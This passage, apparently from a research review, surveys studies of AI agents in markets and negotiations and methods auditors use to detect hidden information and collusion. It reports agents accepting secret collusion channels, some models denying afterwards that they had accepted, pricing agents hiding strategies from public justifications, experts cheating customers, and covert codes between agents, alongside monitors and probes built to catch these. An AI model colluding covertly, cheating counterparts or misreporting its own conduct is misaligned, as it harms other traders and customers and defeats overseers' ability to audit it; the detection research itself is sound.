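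In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say in their paper that there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strong for the learning bias, where no algorithm is punishing another, but weaker for price-trigger strategies, which fit the usual definition of tacit collusion. Dou and colleagues point out that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, so current law largely fails to cover either mechanism.

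It is less clear how often this would happen in real markets. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, so a firm would have to train its algorithms in a simulator, as some hedge funds already do. Language models can trade without such training, but they may not restrain their trading. In Tran and Yu's experiment, for example, GPT-5.5 traded almost competitively.

### Sellers with unequal data

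Among the oil firms and the trading algorithms, shared information and collusion seem to have worked together. But information that only one party has can make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested this with two sellers that both ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1. One could see both sellers' past prices, and the other only its own. Over ten runs, their average price was $1.57, about 12.5% below the $1.80 that sellers charged when both could see all prices, and 7% above the competitive price of $1.47.

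In a representative run, the better-informed seller tried charging $1.65, but its rival stayed at $1.60. The better-informed seller then settled at $1.55. The experiment's demand formula gives the profit per period at these prices, on the same scale as in the earlier pricing experiments:

| | Better-informed seller | Other seller |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal data ($1.55 and $1.60) | 27.7 | 24.8 |
| Equal data (both at $1.80) | 32.7 | 32.7 |

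The better-informed seller earned 12% more than its rival, but 15% less than it would have if both had charged $1.80. In this market, a payoff gap between the sellers would suggest unequal information, and high profits for both would suggest collusion.

The result for GPT-5-mini is harder to interpret, because its agents charged more than a monopolist would. Unequal data lowered their average price from $2.31 to $2.09. If both sellers had charged the average price, each one's profit would have risen from 23.9 to 31.8, so unequal data may have helped them.

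The same paper also tested what happens when more sellers enter. With two, three, four and five sellers, the DeepSeek agents charged $1.80, $2.00, $1.63 and $1.51. The third seller evidently joined the collusion, because $2.00 is exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge under the experiment's demand formula. The paper reports that five sellers charged only 3% more than the competitive price, but that figure is based on the competitive price for two sellers. The formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five sellers, so they charged about 15% more than that. An auditor therefore can't assume that a new competitor has ended the collusion, especially if the newcomer runs on the same model.

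### A secret channel and a secret hint

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would accept an unfair advantage they were free to refuse. One of its two games was Liar's Bar, in which four players put cards face down, say what the cards are, and can challenge the previous player's claim. The researchers offered one agent a secret channel for messaging a partner, or secret strategic hints for both of them. The agent chose its partner, who also had to agree.

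The standard offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. A neutral version described it as private and exclusive but not unfair. The table shows how often each model accepted.

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Hint, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hint, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B, Qwen2.5-7B and four Llama 3 and 3.1 models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
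| GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models were more likely to refuse a tool described as unfair, but most of them accepted it when the description was neutral. This matters because anyone offering trading agents a shared tip would have little reason to call it unfair.

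Neither the hints nor the channel separates private information from collusion. In Liar's Bar, the hints told partners not to challenge each other and to challenge everyone else, which is an instruction to collude. The channel carried both information and agreements. In games between small open models, about 80% of the messages revealed the sender's cards, and 74% included a promise not to challenge the partner.

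Partners with the channel scored an average of 31.8 points per game, and 10.3 without it. The scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from knowing each other's cards and how much from the promises. The drop in the partners' rate of challenging, from 98% to 31%, is more informative. A player who knew another's cards and wanted only to win would challenge that player's bluffs more accurately, so letting a known bluff pass makes sense only if the two are cooperating.

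Asking the agents may not help, so the auditor should check records of the offers and messages instead. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newest models whether they had accepted a tool under the neutral wording. When the questioner could see only the agent's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it, the two GPT models sometimes did, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

### Groups that share privileged information

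Card players who share their hands and protect each other's bluffs have private information and are also colluding. The same would be true of trading agents that received the same confidential tip and agreed to trade on it slowly. For such a group, the auditor should test separately whether the members know more than the public and whether they compete with each other.

The second test becomes easier as the group grows. In the model Dou and colleagues use, ten informed agents that compete move the price 91% of the way to the true value, but ten that collude move it only halfway. With the same price impact, the colluding group also earns about three times as much. The students in Miami shared a tip but seem to have competed, since they kept buying NO as it became more expensive.

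A weak tip can make competing agents look like a cartel. Ten agents that could foresee only 55% of the difference between the expected and true values would move the price about halfway even while competing. The auditor can look for a price-trigger strategy by checking whether the agents all trade more aggressively after an unexplained jump in the price. Agents that merely share information have no reason to do this. But agents with a shared learning bias don't do it either, so failing to find this reaction doesn't prove that the agents are competing.

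The market's rules determine whether using private information or coordinating is an offence. Neighbouring oil firms could lawfully have done both, because they learned about the deposits from their own wells and the government allowed firms to bid jointly. An exchange that bans both trading on confidential tips and agreements between traders could act on proof of either.

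## Inferring hidden information in negotiations

When two agents bargain directly over a used car or a supply contract, the auditor has no market price to compare the deal with and no order flow to measure. The auditor has only the offers, the split of the gains, and perhaps the messages.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for an item and a seller would accept as little as $60. These limits are called their reservation prices. A deal at any price in between creates a total gain of $40, and a price of $80 splits it evenly. A seller who knows the buyer's limit might hold out for $95 and take $35 of the $40.

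A seller who knows nothing about the buyer could also get $95 by being stubborn or by negotiating well. The difference between the two sellers appears only when they deal with other buyers. Suppose equal numbers of buyers have limits of $80, $100 and $120. A stubborn seller who always insists on $95 loses the $80 buyers and gains an average of $23 per negotiation. A seller who knows each buyer's limit and asks for $5 less sells to all three groups, at $75, $95 and $115, and gains an average of $35. Both sellers charge the $100 buyers the same price, but only the informed seller's price changes with the buyer's limit.

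### The opening-offer test

An auditor can therefore check whether an agent's opening offers track the other side's reservation price. Final prices are less useful because they tend to rise with buyers' limits even if the sellers are uninformed, since no sensible buyer agrees to pay more than its limit. Agents also learn about each other lawfully as they talk. Those in *From Chats to Markets* (2026) estimate the opponent's reservation price before every message. An agent that makes the first offer has not yet had a chance to learn from the conversation.

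The test requires the negotiators' actual limits, which humans usually keep in their heads. An AI agent's limit is often written in its instructions, so a platform that can obtain both sides' instructions can run the test.

The auditor measures a residual correlation, as in the test for collusive bidding, but between an agent's opening offers and the other side's limits. The public facts to account for include the item's condition and usual price. For an agent that knows only such facts, the correlation should be close to zero. To detect a true correlation of r, the auditor needs about

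n = ((z_alpha + z_power) / artanh r)² + 3

negotiations, where artanh r is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). With the same z-values as in the test for luck, a correlation of 0.3 takes about 68 negotiations for 80% power in a one-sided 5% test. Each public fact that the auditor accounts for adds one more. A correlation of 0.6 would take only 16 negotiations, and a correlation of 0.1 would take about 620.

As with bids, an honest agent can fail the test if the auditor leaves out a public fact. For example, a buyer's neighbourhood might predict both the buyer's limit and the seller's opening price. If both have a correlation of 0.55 with the neighbourhood, that alone produces a correlation of 0.3 between them. The auditor should also account for the agent's own limit, because a rise in metal prices may raise both a seller's costs and its customers' budgets.

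The agent may also have learned the buyer's limit before the negotiation began, either by bargaining with the same buyer earlier or by seeing a budget the buyer had announced. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, one agent posted publicly that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle, so a seller could have used that figure without a secret source.

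The test also depends on the order of events. In the bargaining game from *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the seller always posts a price first. The test would work for sellers but not for buyers, because a buyer's first offer responds to a price that may already reflect the seller's limit. Clients may also raise their limits after seeing an asking price, so the auditor should use the limits they set beforehand.

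An agent can pass the test and still have a hidden informational advantage. For example, an informed seller could open every negotiation at the same price and use the buyer's limit only to decide when to stop conceding.

### When one agent knows the other's limit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that an agent that knew the other side's limit got the worse price, the opposite of what economic theory generally predicts. The researchers had two copies of the same model bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap, and varied only what each copy knew. An agent that did not know the other's limit knew the range from which it had been drawn. Bargaining lasted up to six rounds, and in each round both agents submitted a price and a message at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of their prices once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

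The table averages the results for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and converts them into prices for the buyer with a $100 limit and the seller with a $60 limit.

| Who knows the other's limit | Seller's share of the gain | Price in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 46% | $78 |
| Only the seller | 34% | $74 |
| Only the buyer | 65% | $86 |
| Neither | 52% | $81 |

When only one agent knew the other's limit, the informed agent got the worse deal with all five models, so an auditor who suspected whichever agent earned more would have accused the wrong one.

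Uninformed agents finished ahead because they opened near the most favourable end of the range they had been given, even though they then conceded a lot. Their opening offer was beyond anything the other side could accept in 66% of cases for buyers and 71% for sellers, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew both limits. Their informed opponents opened slightly more modestly, and conceded more, than informed agents did when both sides were informed.

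The result may not generalize, because each model bargained only with itself and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did not show the effect. Training can also teach an agent to use what it knows. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer that knew the seller's limit, rewarding it for profit. Compared with the untrained model, it lowered the price by about 45% of the available gain ($18 in the example) when only it knew the other side's limit, and by about 20% ($8) when neither side knew the other's. Part of the difference may come from practice, because the agent had trained with knowledge of the seller's limit.

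These opening offers suggest a quicker test than the correlation. If uninformed agents overshoot the other side's limit about two-thirds of the time, one would stay within it three times in a row by luck at most 4% of the time. An agent that overshoots only 5% to 7% of the time would do so at least 80% of the time. But the auditor first has to know how often honest agents of the same kind overshoot. A timid agent would also stay within every limit, although its openings would not track the limits.

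Language-model agents also failed to profit from information in a more complicated negotiation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, warranty and delivery date. They varied which side received a ranked summary of the other's priorities and ran 100 negotiations per condition. When only the seller had a summary, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither had one. Giving both sides a summary raised their combined score only from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal deal is worth 1.

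The informed agents understood the summaries, and their written reasoning correctly identified the other side's priorities early on. But the final deals depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the agents valued. An auditor could have detected the seller's extra information by reading its reasoning, but not by looking for unusually good deals.

### Who makes the last offer

Information is worth more to an agent that can make a final offer. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied what ten models knew about each other's limits. In their shortest bargaining game, one agent names a price and the other can only accept or reject it. For negotiations that ended in a deal, the table shows the average share of the gain that went to sellers running on GPT-5.1, and the price that share corresponds to in the example.

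| | Both know only that a deal is possible | Both know both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Seller names the price | 68.8% ($88) | 97.3% ($99) |
| Buyer names the price | 27.4% ($71) | 0.4% ($60) |

In each column the two agents have equally detailed information about each other, so the $39 gap in the second column comes entirely from who made the offer. That is more than three times the $12 gap between informed and uninformed sellers in the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues. The $39 gap shrank to about $17 with six messages instead of two.

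Erdogan and colleagues also gave exact information to only one side. When an informed seller named the price, its average gain was higher than in the first column's condition for all ten models. When the buyer named the price, the seller's gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten. A seller that can only accept or reject already knows its own limit, so knowing the buyer's limit helps it little. The comparison is imperfect because the buyer in these games no longer knew whether a profitable price existed.

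The informed side did gain in an auction where three buyers and three sellers all submitted prices at once. In all four models tested, giving exact values and costs only to sellers raised the sellers' share of the gains, and giving them only to buyers lowered it. An auditor should therefore compare an agent only with others that bargained under the same rules and in the same position.

### Sellers who know more than their customers

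In some markets, such as car repair and medical treatment, the seller knows what the customer needs but the customer does not. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such a market with four experts and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each customer is equally likely to have a minor or a serious problem, and only the expert can tell which. The expert can provide a cheap treatment, which costs the expert 2 and cures only minor problems, or an expensive one, which costs 6 and cures both kinds. A cure is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who doesn't go to an expert gets 1.6.

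Theory predicts that self-interested experts will always give the cheap treatment, and that competition will push its price down to 3. The expert then earns 3 − 2 = 1 per customer, and the customer earns 10/2 − 3 = 2 on average. If customers can verify which treatment they received, competition leads to honest treatment at prices of 3 and 7. Customers then earn 5 on average, and experts still earn 1. The experts' hidden knowledge costs each customer 3 on average and brings the experts no extra profit, so an auditor who looked for unusually profitable experts would miss it.

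In 16-round simulations, the experts kept cheating customers unless they were instructed to care about others' outcomes. Prices still stayed low, and customers generally kept more of the gains than in comparable experiments with people. Letting customers recognise experts who had treated them before had no consistent effect on welfare. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* likewise reports that agents selling goods online exploited weaknesses in reputation systems.

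Erlei and Meub varied the market's rules, the experts' objectives and the role of reputation, but the experts always knew more than the customers, so the simulations don't measure what their extra knowledge was worth. To detect the experts' cheating, an auditor would have to compare each treatment with the problem the expert had diagnosed.

### Unequal agents with equal information

As in Galanis's prediction markets, a more capable agent can earn more without better sources. Anthropic's Project Deal measured this in a market for real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained on their behalf without further human involvement. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable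 model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. The buyer's agent had announced its $100 budget before the $65 sale, so the Opus seller didn't need to find it out. An auditor who saw only the two prices might reasonably suspect that this seller had worked out the buyer's budget.

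People represented by the weaker model did not seem to notice. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results. If they had chosen at random, at least 17 would have preferred Opus about 17% of the time. At the online poker sites, the victims started the investigation, but an auditor of AI negotiations can't count on victims to complain.

In Project Deal, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel with employees' books, again found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

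Other instructions can strongly affect the outcome. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They told the agents how much each side would lose from delay. The experiment's design could explain some of the variation in how agents divided the gains, and these patience settings accounted for 90% of that explainable variation. An operator can therefore get better terms by making an agent more patient, without any information about the other side.

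The buyer's share also depended on which provider's model was bargaining. The buyer always had private information about demand and the seller never did, so the information gap was the same for every model. When models bargained against themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. In the example, those shares give prices of $84, $80 and $72. That $12 range is as large as the effect of switching which side knew the other's limit in the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, although the two experiments used different bargaining rules.

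A capability score would not fully correct for such differences. Among OpenAI's models, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%, as expected. But Qwen's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' leading models, less than any other seller in those pairings. An auditor who expected equally capable models to split the gains evenly might suspect the buyers of knowing the lowest price the Qwen model would accept. A fairer baseline is the usual result for the same two models in the same roles, with the same patience settings.

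### Agents that reveal their own limits

Some agents tell the other side their client's limit. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models by having them negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated client. Depending on the model, the agent stated the client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In one dispute with an internet provider, the agent asked for a credit of $165 but added that its client would file a formal complaint if she got less than $145. The provider's agent settled at exactly $145.

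Liu measured how much such a disclosure reduces an agent's gain by using a scripted counterpart that offers exactly the stated limit and then refuses to move. A simple rule-based agent obtained 70% of the best achievable gain against this counterpart. When Liu added one sentence stating the agent's limit, the agent obtained nothing beyond that limit. For two language models, the same kind of sentence reduced the gain by about 30% of the best achievable gain. That figure covers negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the added sentence, and in which the model had not revealed its limit unprompted.

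This is close to a worst case, because real language-model counterparts often fail to exploit the other side's limit even when they know it. But a counterpart that does exploit a disclosed limit will look just like one with a secret source, because its profits will be high and any offer it makes after the disclosure may match the limit exactly.

A negotiator can sometimes learn the other side's hidden information just by asking for it. A test in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) has an agent try to sell a used car for $15,000, with a secret minimum of $12,000. The buyer first asks for the lowest price the seller would take. If the agent answers truthfully, the buyer could pay up to $3,000 less.

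The auditor should therefore search the messages for stated limits before running the opening-offer test. Liu's software counts a limit as disclosed when the figure appears in the same sentence as words about a limit or authority, unless the figure repeats the other side's offer. Such a search will miss paraphrases and can't detect a limit that the counterpart inferred from the size of the agent's concessions. If a limit was disclosed before the suspect's first offer, the auditor should exclude that negotiation and any later ones between the same parties.

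Agents also misstate their limits, and an auditor can use this. In one negotiation run by Erdogan and colleagues, a seller whose cost was 22.4 rejected an offer of 25 as "below my cost". The buyer then reasoned privately that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25 and raised its offer to 26. A buyer that knew the true cost would have had no reason to believe the claim. If an agent's offers regularly follow the other side's true limits even when the other side misstates them, the agent probably has another source of information.

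## Confirming a suspicion by changing what agents know

A trading log mixes the effects of an agent's information with those of its ability, speed and choice of markets. An auditor who controls what the agent receives can change the information without changing the rest. Suppose the auditor tosses a coin for each event to decide whether agent A gets a suspected data feed. A's model, speed and market preferences are the same with or without the feed, so any difference in its results comes from the feed or from luck. The auditor can calculate how often luck alone would produce a difference that large. Comparing A with copies run on public data can suggest that A had some extra information, but withholding a feed can show which source it came from.

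### Withholding a source at random

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record every prompt, data feed and message that reaches A and a group of matched agents, with arrival times.
2. For each new event, toss a coin to decide whether A receives the suspected source. When withholding it, put public text of similar length in its place, and don't tell A or its operator.
3. On the same events, replace a harmless item of similar length in the matched agents' prompts.
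4. Compare the change in A's average profit with the change in theirs.

Each coin toss covers a whole event because contracts on the same event often win or lose together. The third step shows whether tampering with a prompt is enough to make an agent trade worse.

The auditor also has to delete any information from the source that A has already recorded. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent receives a false headline about Nvidia on day 1. The agent stores the belief that Nvidia's outlook is positive and buys shares on days 3 and 5. Cutting off the news feed on day 2 would not prevent either purchase.

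Suppose A wins 55% of its 50-cent contracts with the feed and 50% without it, while the other 19 agents win 50% on both sets of events. The effect of the feed is A's change minus theirs:

(50 − 55) − (50 − 50) = −5 percentage points.

Each point is worth a cent per contract, so losing the feed costs A its entire 5-cent edge.

Showing that A's results depend on the feed takes more trades than showing that A has an edge at all, because the auditor is comparing two averages that are both subject to luck. Each average needs twice as many trades as one compared with a fixed number. For 80% power at the 5% threshold, that means about 1,235 contracts with the feed and 1,235 without, or 2,470 in total, compared with 620 for the original test. Subtracting the results of 19 independent agents adds a little noise and raises the total to about 2,600. If all the agents tend to win and lose together, this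 subtraction removes noise instead. If each event has ten contracts whose results have a correlation of 0.2, A would need about 6,900 contracts.

Replaying A's decisions requires fewer contracts. The auditor takes the recorded prompt for each contract, removes the feed and asks the same model which side it would take. Both decisions are judged against the same outcome, so only contracts on which A changes sides affect the comparison. Suppose A changes sides on 20% of contracts, and its original choice wins 62.5% of those. Its win rate without the feed is then 5 points lower, as before, but about 490 contracts are enough to detect the difference. Language models also change some answers at random, and if this affected another 20% of contracts, the number needed would double to about 980. The auditor should again use only trades made after A came under suspicion.

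A clear effect would show that agent A used the feed and profited from it, but not that the feed was privileged. Finding no effect wouldn't exonerate agent A, because it might get the same tip from a second source.

Withholding information can't test a trader who received only one tip, like the soldier accused of betting on the Maduro raid, because there is no later tip to withhold. A live test also means knowingly letting A trade on what may be privileged information half the time, at other traders' expense. Replay avoids that, but only if the records are complete.

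### Legislators who became leaders

Researchers can't randomly assign what politicians know, but a promotion can change it. Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, compared the stock trades of members of the US Congress before and after they became party leaders. According to Dinerstein, in *The Congressional Stock Portfolio*, 47 people held posts such as Speaker, floor leader or whip between 1995 and 2021, and 20 of them traded both before and after promotion. Wei and Zhou matched each leader with an ordinary member of similar age and time in office, and of the same party, chamber and sex where possible.

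Before promotion, the future leaders and their peers did about equally badly. Afterwards, the leaders outperformed their peers by "up to 47" percentage points a year, as Dinerstein quotes the paper. "Up to" suggests that 47 is the top of a range rather than a typical leader's gain. Over six months, Dinerstein reports gains of up to 29% on purchases and 24.5% on sales.

The design resembles the test of agent A. Comparing leaders with their own earlier records removes the effect of any lasting talent for picking stocks, and subtracting their peers' change removes the effect of anything that happened to everyone, such as a rising market. But promotion is not random, and it changes more than what leaders know. *Leaders in Congress outperform rank-and-file lawmakers on stock trades* (Ma, 2025) reports that companies whose shares leaders owned tended to win more federal contracts, and that the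 leaders' parties were more likely to vote for bills that helped those companies. The equivalent in the agent test would be giving agent A both a data feed and some influence over how some of the events turned out.

Some results point more specifically to information. In *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance* (2025), Wei and Zhou report that leaders' trades predicted the kind of company news that executives know in advance, such as a dividend increase, but not outside shocks such as lawsuits. Leaders also did especially well with companies that had donated to their campaigns or were based in their home states. Influence over legislation explains these patterns less easily, although a company that wins federal contracts may also raise its dividend.

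The small sample of 20 leaders is a serious weakness because a few successful holdings could account for much of the average. In July 2024, well before the study appeared, the economist Bruce Sacerdote told Connecticut Public (2024) that "a couple of good picks dominate everything" in such comparisons, and mentioned Nancy Pelosi's holdings in Nvidia and other technology companies.

Chen and Sacerdote (2026) later examined trades by all members of Congress and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023 in *Capital in the Capitol*. On average, legislators' portfolios matched the market at best. Their holdings followed professional analysts' recommendations, and their timing followed the mood of small investors on social media. This is strong evidence against a general advantage in Congress, but it doesn't contradict Wei and Zhou, who also found that ordinary members traded poorly. If 20 of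 the 535 members each gained 47 percentage points a year, the average across all members would rise by less than 2 points.

Even if the leaders' advantage is real, it may not come from privileged information. Dinerstein notes that Wei and Zhou do not claim to have proved illegal trading, and that knowing which bills are coming could explain some of the gains. A platform can separate influence from information more clearly by changing an agent's data but not its powers.

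### Replaying a message in different words

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, tests two agents for covert collusion by rewording a message from one to the other while keeping its meaning. The rewording should change how the recipient reacts if the two have agreed on a code hidden in the wording, but not otherwise. Withholding the message altogether would prove little, because that could change an honest agent's behaviour too.

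The experiment used a small version of the double auction in which Agrawal and colleagues let sellers exchange messages. Three sellers and three buyers, all running on the model DeepSeek v4-flash, traded for ten simulated hours. One seller's messages came from a script. In ten markets a second seller had private instructions for decoding them, and in another ten it did not.

For each of 40 moments per type, Denamganaï took the second seller's recorded prompt and collected five replies to the original message and five to the reworded one. He sorted the replies by whether the seller lowered, held, raised or withdrew its price. The distance between the two sets is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares of each action. For example, if the seller holds its price in four of five replies to the original message and lowers it in one, but holds in one and lowers in four after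 the rewording, the distance is 0.6. He used five more replies to the original message to estimate how much distance arises from randomness alone, and subtracted that amount.

He then put an outsider in the same position, using a fresh copy of the model that had the same public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes. The gap in the table is the partner's distance minus the outsider's. The last column shows how often another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, reported collusion after reading all the sellers' messages.

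| Type of market | Gap (95% interval) | Markets flagged from messages |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, intention stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and private code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, with a statement that agrees with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
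| Code, with a statement that contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

The last two rows cover different hours of the same ten markets. The gap was large wherever the partner had a code and close to zero elsewhere. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged none of the 50 markets when it read only the scripted seller's messages, but nearly all of them when it read everyone's messages, including nine of the ten honest markets.

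Those nine markets may not be clear false positives. Denamganaï counts them as honest because nobody had told the sellers to collude, but the unscripted sellers talked openly about price floors, which a competition authority might well object to. Even so, the monitor flagged fewer markets with the code alone than without it, so it did not help detect the code.

The replay test's results come from one model, with ten markets of each type and colluders who did not know about the test. The test cannot detect a code carried by the meaning of a message, because rewording preserves the meaning. It also missed the pair that shared a reward but had no code, because their messages contained nothing hidden. An auditor with access to the prompts could look for that kind of collusion by deleting the sentence about the shared reward and checking whether prices fall.

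The test also has a practical problem, because the auditor has to find and remove the partner's private instructions and notes to build the outsider. An auditor with that much access could simply read them, and the notes mentioned the code in all 40 sampled moments. The test would be more valuable for a convention that no agent has written down, but Denamganaï did not test one. If such a convention came from the model's training, the outsider might share it, and the gap would shrink.

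### Measuring harm to a shared task

A private channel is not necessarily harmful. Two agents may use one to divide up work efficiently, so the auditor also needs to know what the channel did to everyone else. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure this for agents that are supposed to cooperate, for example by sharing out software tasks or transferring hospital patients. Each task has a formula that scores the group's combined choices. The harm done by a coalition is

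best group score − score with the coalition's choices,

with the other agents' choices held at a baseline. Nakamura and colleagues call this regret, though it is not the regret that pricing audits calculate.

Even honest agents rarely find the best solution, so in the paper, the auditor can measure harm against the group's score without collusion instead of the best possible score. Suppose the best possible score is 100, and a group scores 90 in normal operation and 80 when two members have a private channel. The channel then causes a loss of about 10 points. Measuring from the best possible score would give a loss of 20, because it would count ordinary mistakes as collusion.

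Nakamura and colleagues ran a version of this intervention on 19 models, giving two agents a secret channel without telling them to collude. They report that most models showed some tendency to collude. However, in one of their example messages, an agent only claims a task and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which could help the whole group. Other agents planned to collude in their messages but then made harmless choices, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". An auditor who relied on the messages would have wrongly accused these agents of doing harm.

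The measure is harder to apply to a market, where traders have no shared task. The nearest equivalent is the total gain from trade. In Agrawal and colleagues' double auctions, sellers who could talk made about 36 fewer trades per session. Each trade created $20 of value, so the loss was about $720. A cartel that raised prices without reducing the number of trades would not lower the total gain, because it would only move money from buyers to sellers.

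### What agents write about their reasons

Examining agents' written reasoning takes less effort than a rerun, and sometimes it reveals the source of an advantage. The car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment, for instance, correctly described the buyer's priorities in their reasoning. But an agent may leave out important information. Anto and Vazquez gave pricing agents three places to explain themselves: private notes, a public justification, and a structured flag for disclosing their own conduct. Sometimes the public justification hid a strategy that was plain in the notes, and sometimes the notes didn't reveal it either. The flag was the most informative of the three, but none was reliable across the three models tested.

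A regulator's veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive benchmark, while GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the benchmark under every form of oversight and kept its prices just below the regulator's limit. An auditor can learn more from how prices respond to a changed limit than from an agent's explanation of its pricing.

The auditor can also edit an agent's reasoning and see whether its behaviour changes, as Fish and colleagues did with sellers' plans. If the agent makes the same trade after the auditor removes a passage about a tip, it may have had another reason to trade, or the tip may still appear elsewhere in the prompt.

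### What internal probes detect

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces text. Researchers had reported almost perfect results from probes trained to detect collusion. But Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that these probes mostly detect whether somebody told an agent to collude, and are much less informative about whether the agent decided to.

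In their main test, Mohsin and Rahman used 2,500 simulated committee discussions among agents running on Qwen3-14B. In some of them, a hidden group had instructions to steer the committee towards a worse option. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions and refused. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen colluder above a randomly chosen refuser, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The published probe scored 0.46. Another published method, which they had to reconstruct, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

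Training a probe with agents that refused as counterexamples raised its score to 1.00, but most of this came from information in the prompt. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages, leaving only the agents' public writing, the score fell to 0.61, though some of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar input. Repeating the test with two other models and a code-review task gave scores of 0.75 to 0.80, so the probes detect something beyond the instructions.

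Two other pitfalls made earlier results look better than they were:

- **Scoring after the vote.** A rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote, and it could detect nothing before it. The Polymarket screen that counted profit as a sign of inside knowledge has a similar flaw.
- **Comparing probes with text monitors that had nothing to find.** In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the group's option in public before the vote. Even a reader that knew every agent's public position caught only 5% of attempts while falsely flagging 1% of honest discussions.

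A better probe came from agents that all had the same prompt and could join the collusion or refuse. It scored 0.73 at separating colluders from refusers after the instructions were gone. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 45% of attempts to collude. If one discussion in 100 involved collusion, about 31% of its flags would be correct, which is enough to choose cases for a closer look but not to prove collusion. The researchers' probes also scored 0.995 on agents that had learned the collusive goal in training and had no instructions, which reading the prompts would miss.

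A probe that detects what is in an agent's prompt might help an auditor looking for privileged information, since some market rules forbid an agent even to hold certain information. But Mohsin and Rahman tested instructions to collude rather than trading tips, and anyone allowed to read the prompt doesn't need the probe.

### Which records an auditor needs and who has them

Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record for reconstructing a trading agent's decision. In the studies they reviewed, researchers recorded the agents' own reasoning most often and replays on identical inputs least often. None of the studies recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

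The table combines the records that matter most for finding hidden information, adds activations, and gives the party most likely to hold each.

| Record | What it is for | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and data feeds, with arrival times | Checking whether a tip came before the trade, and replaying the decision | Agent's operator |
| Notes and memory | Finding information that outlasts its source | Agent's operator |
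| Human instructions and approvals | Checking whether a person supplied the tip or chose the trade | Agent's operator |
| Model version and settings | Rerunning the same agent | Operator, but the model's provider may retire the version |
| Messages between agents | Finding agreements and testing for codes | Platform that carries them, or both operators |
| Orders, quotes and payoffs by account | Measuring profits and linking accounts | Exchange or broker |
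| Activations | Running probes | Model's provider, or the operator of an open model |

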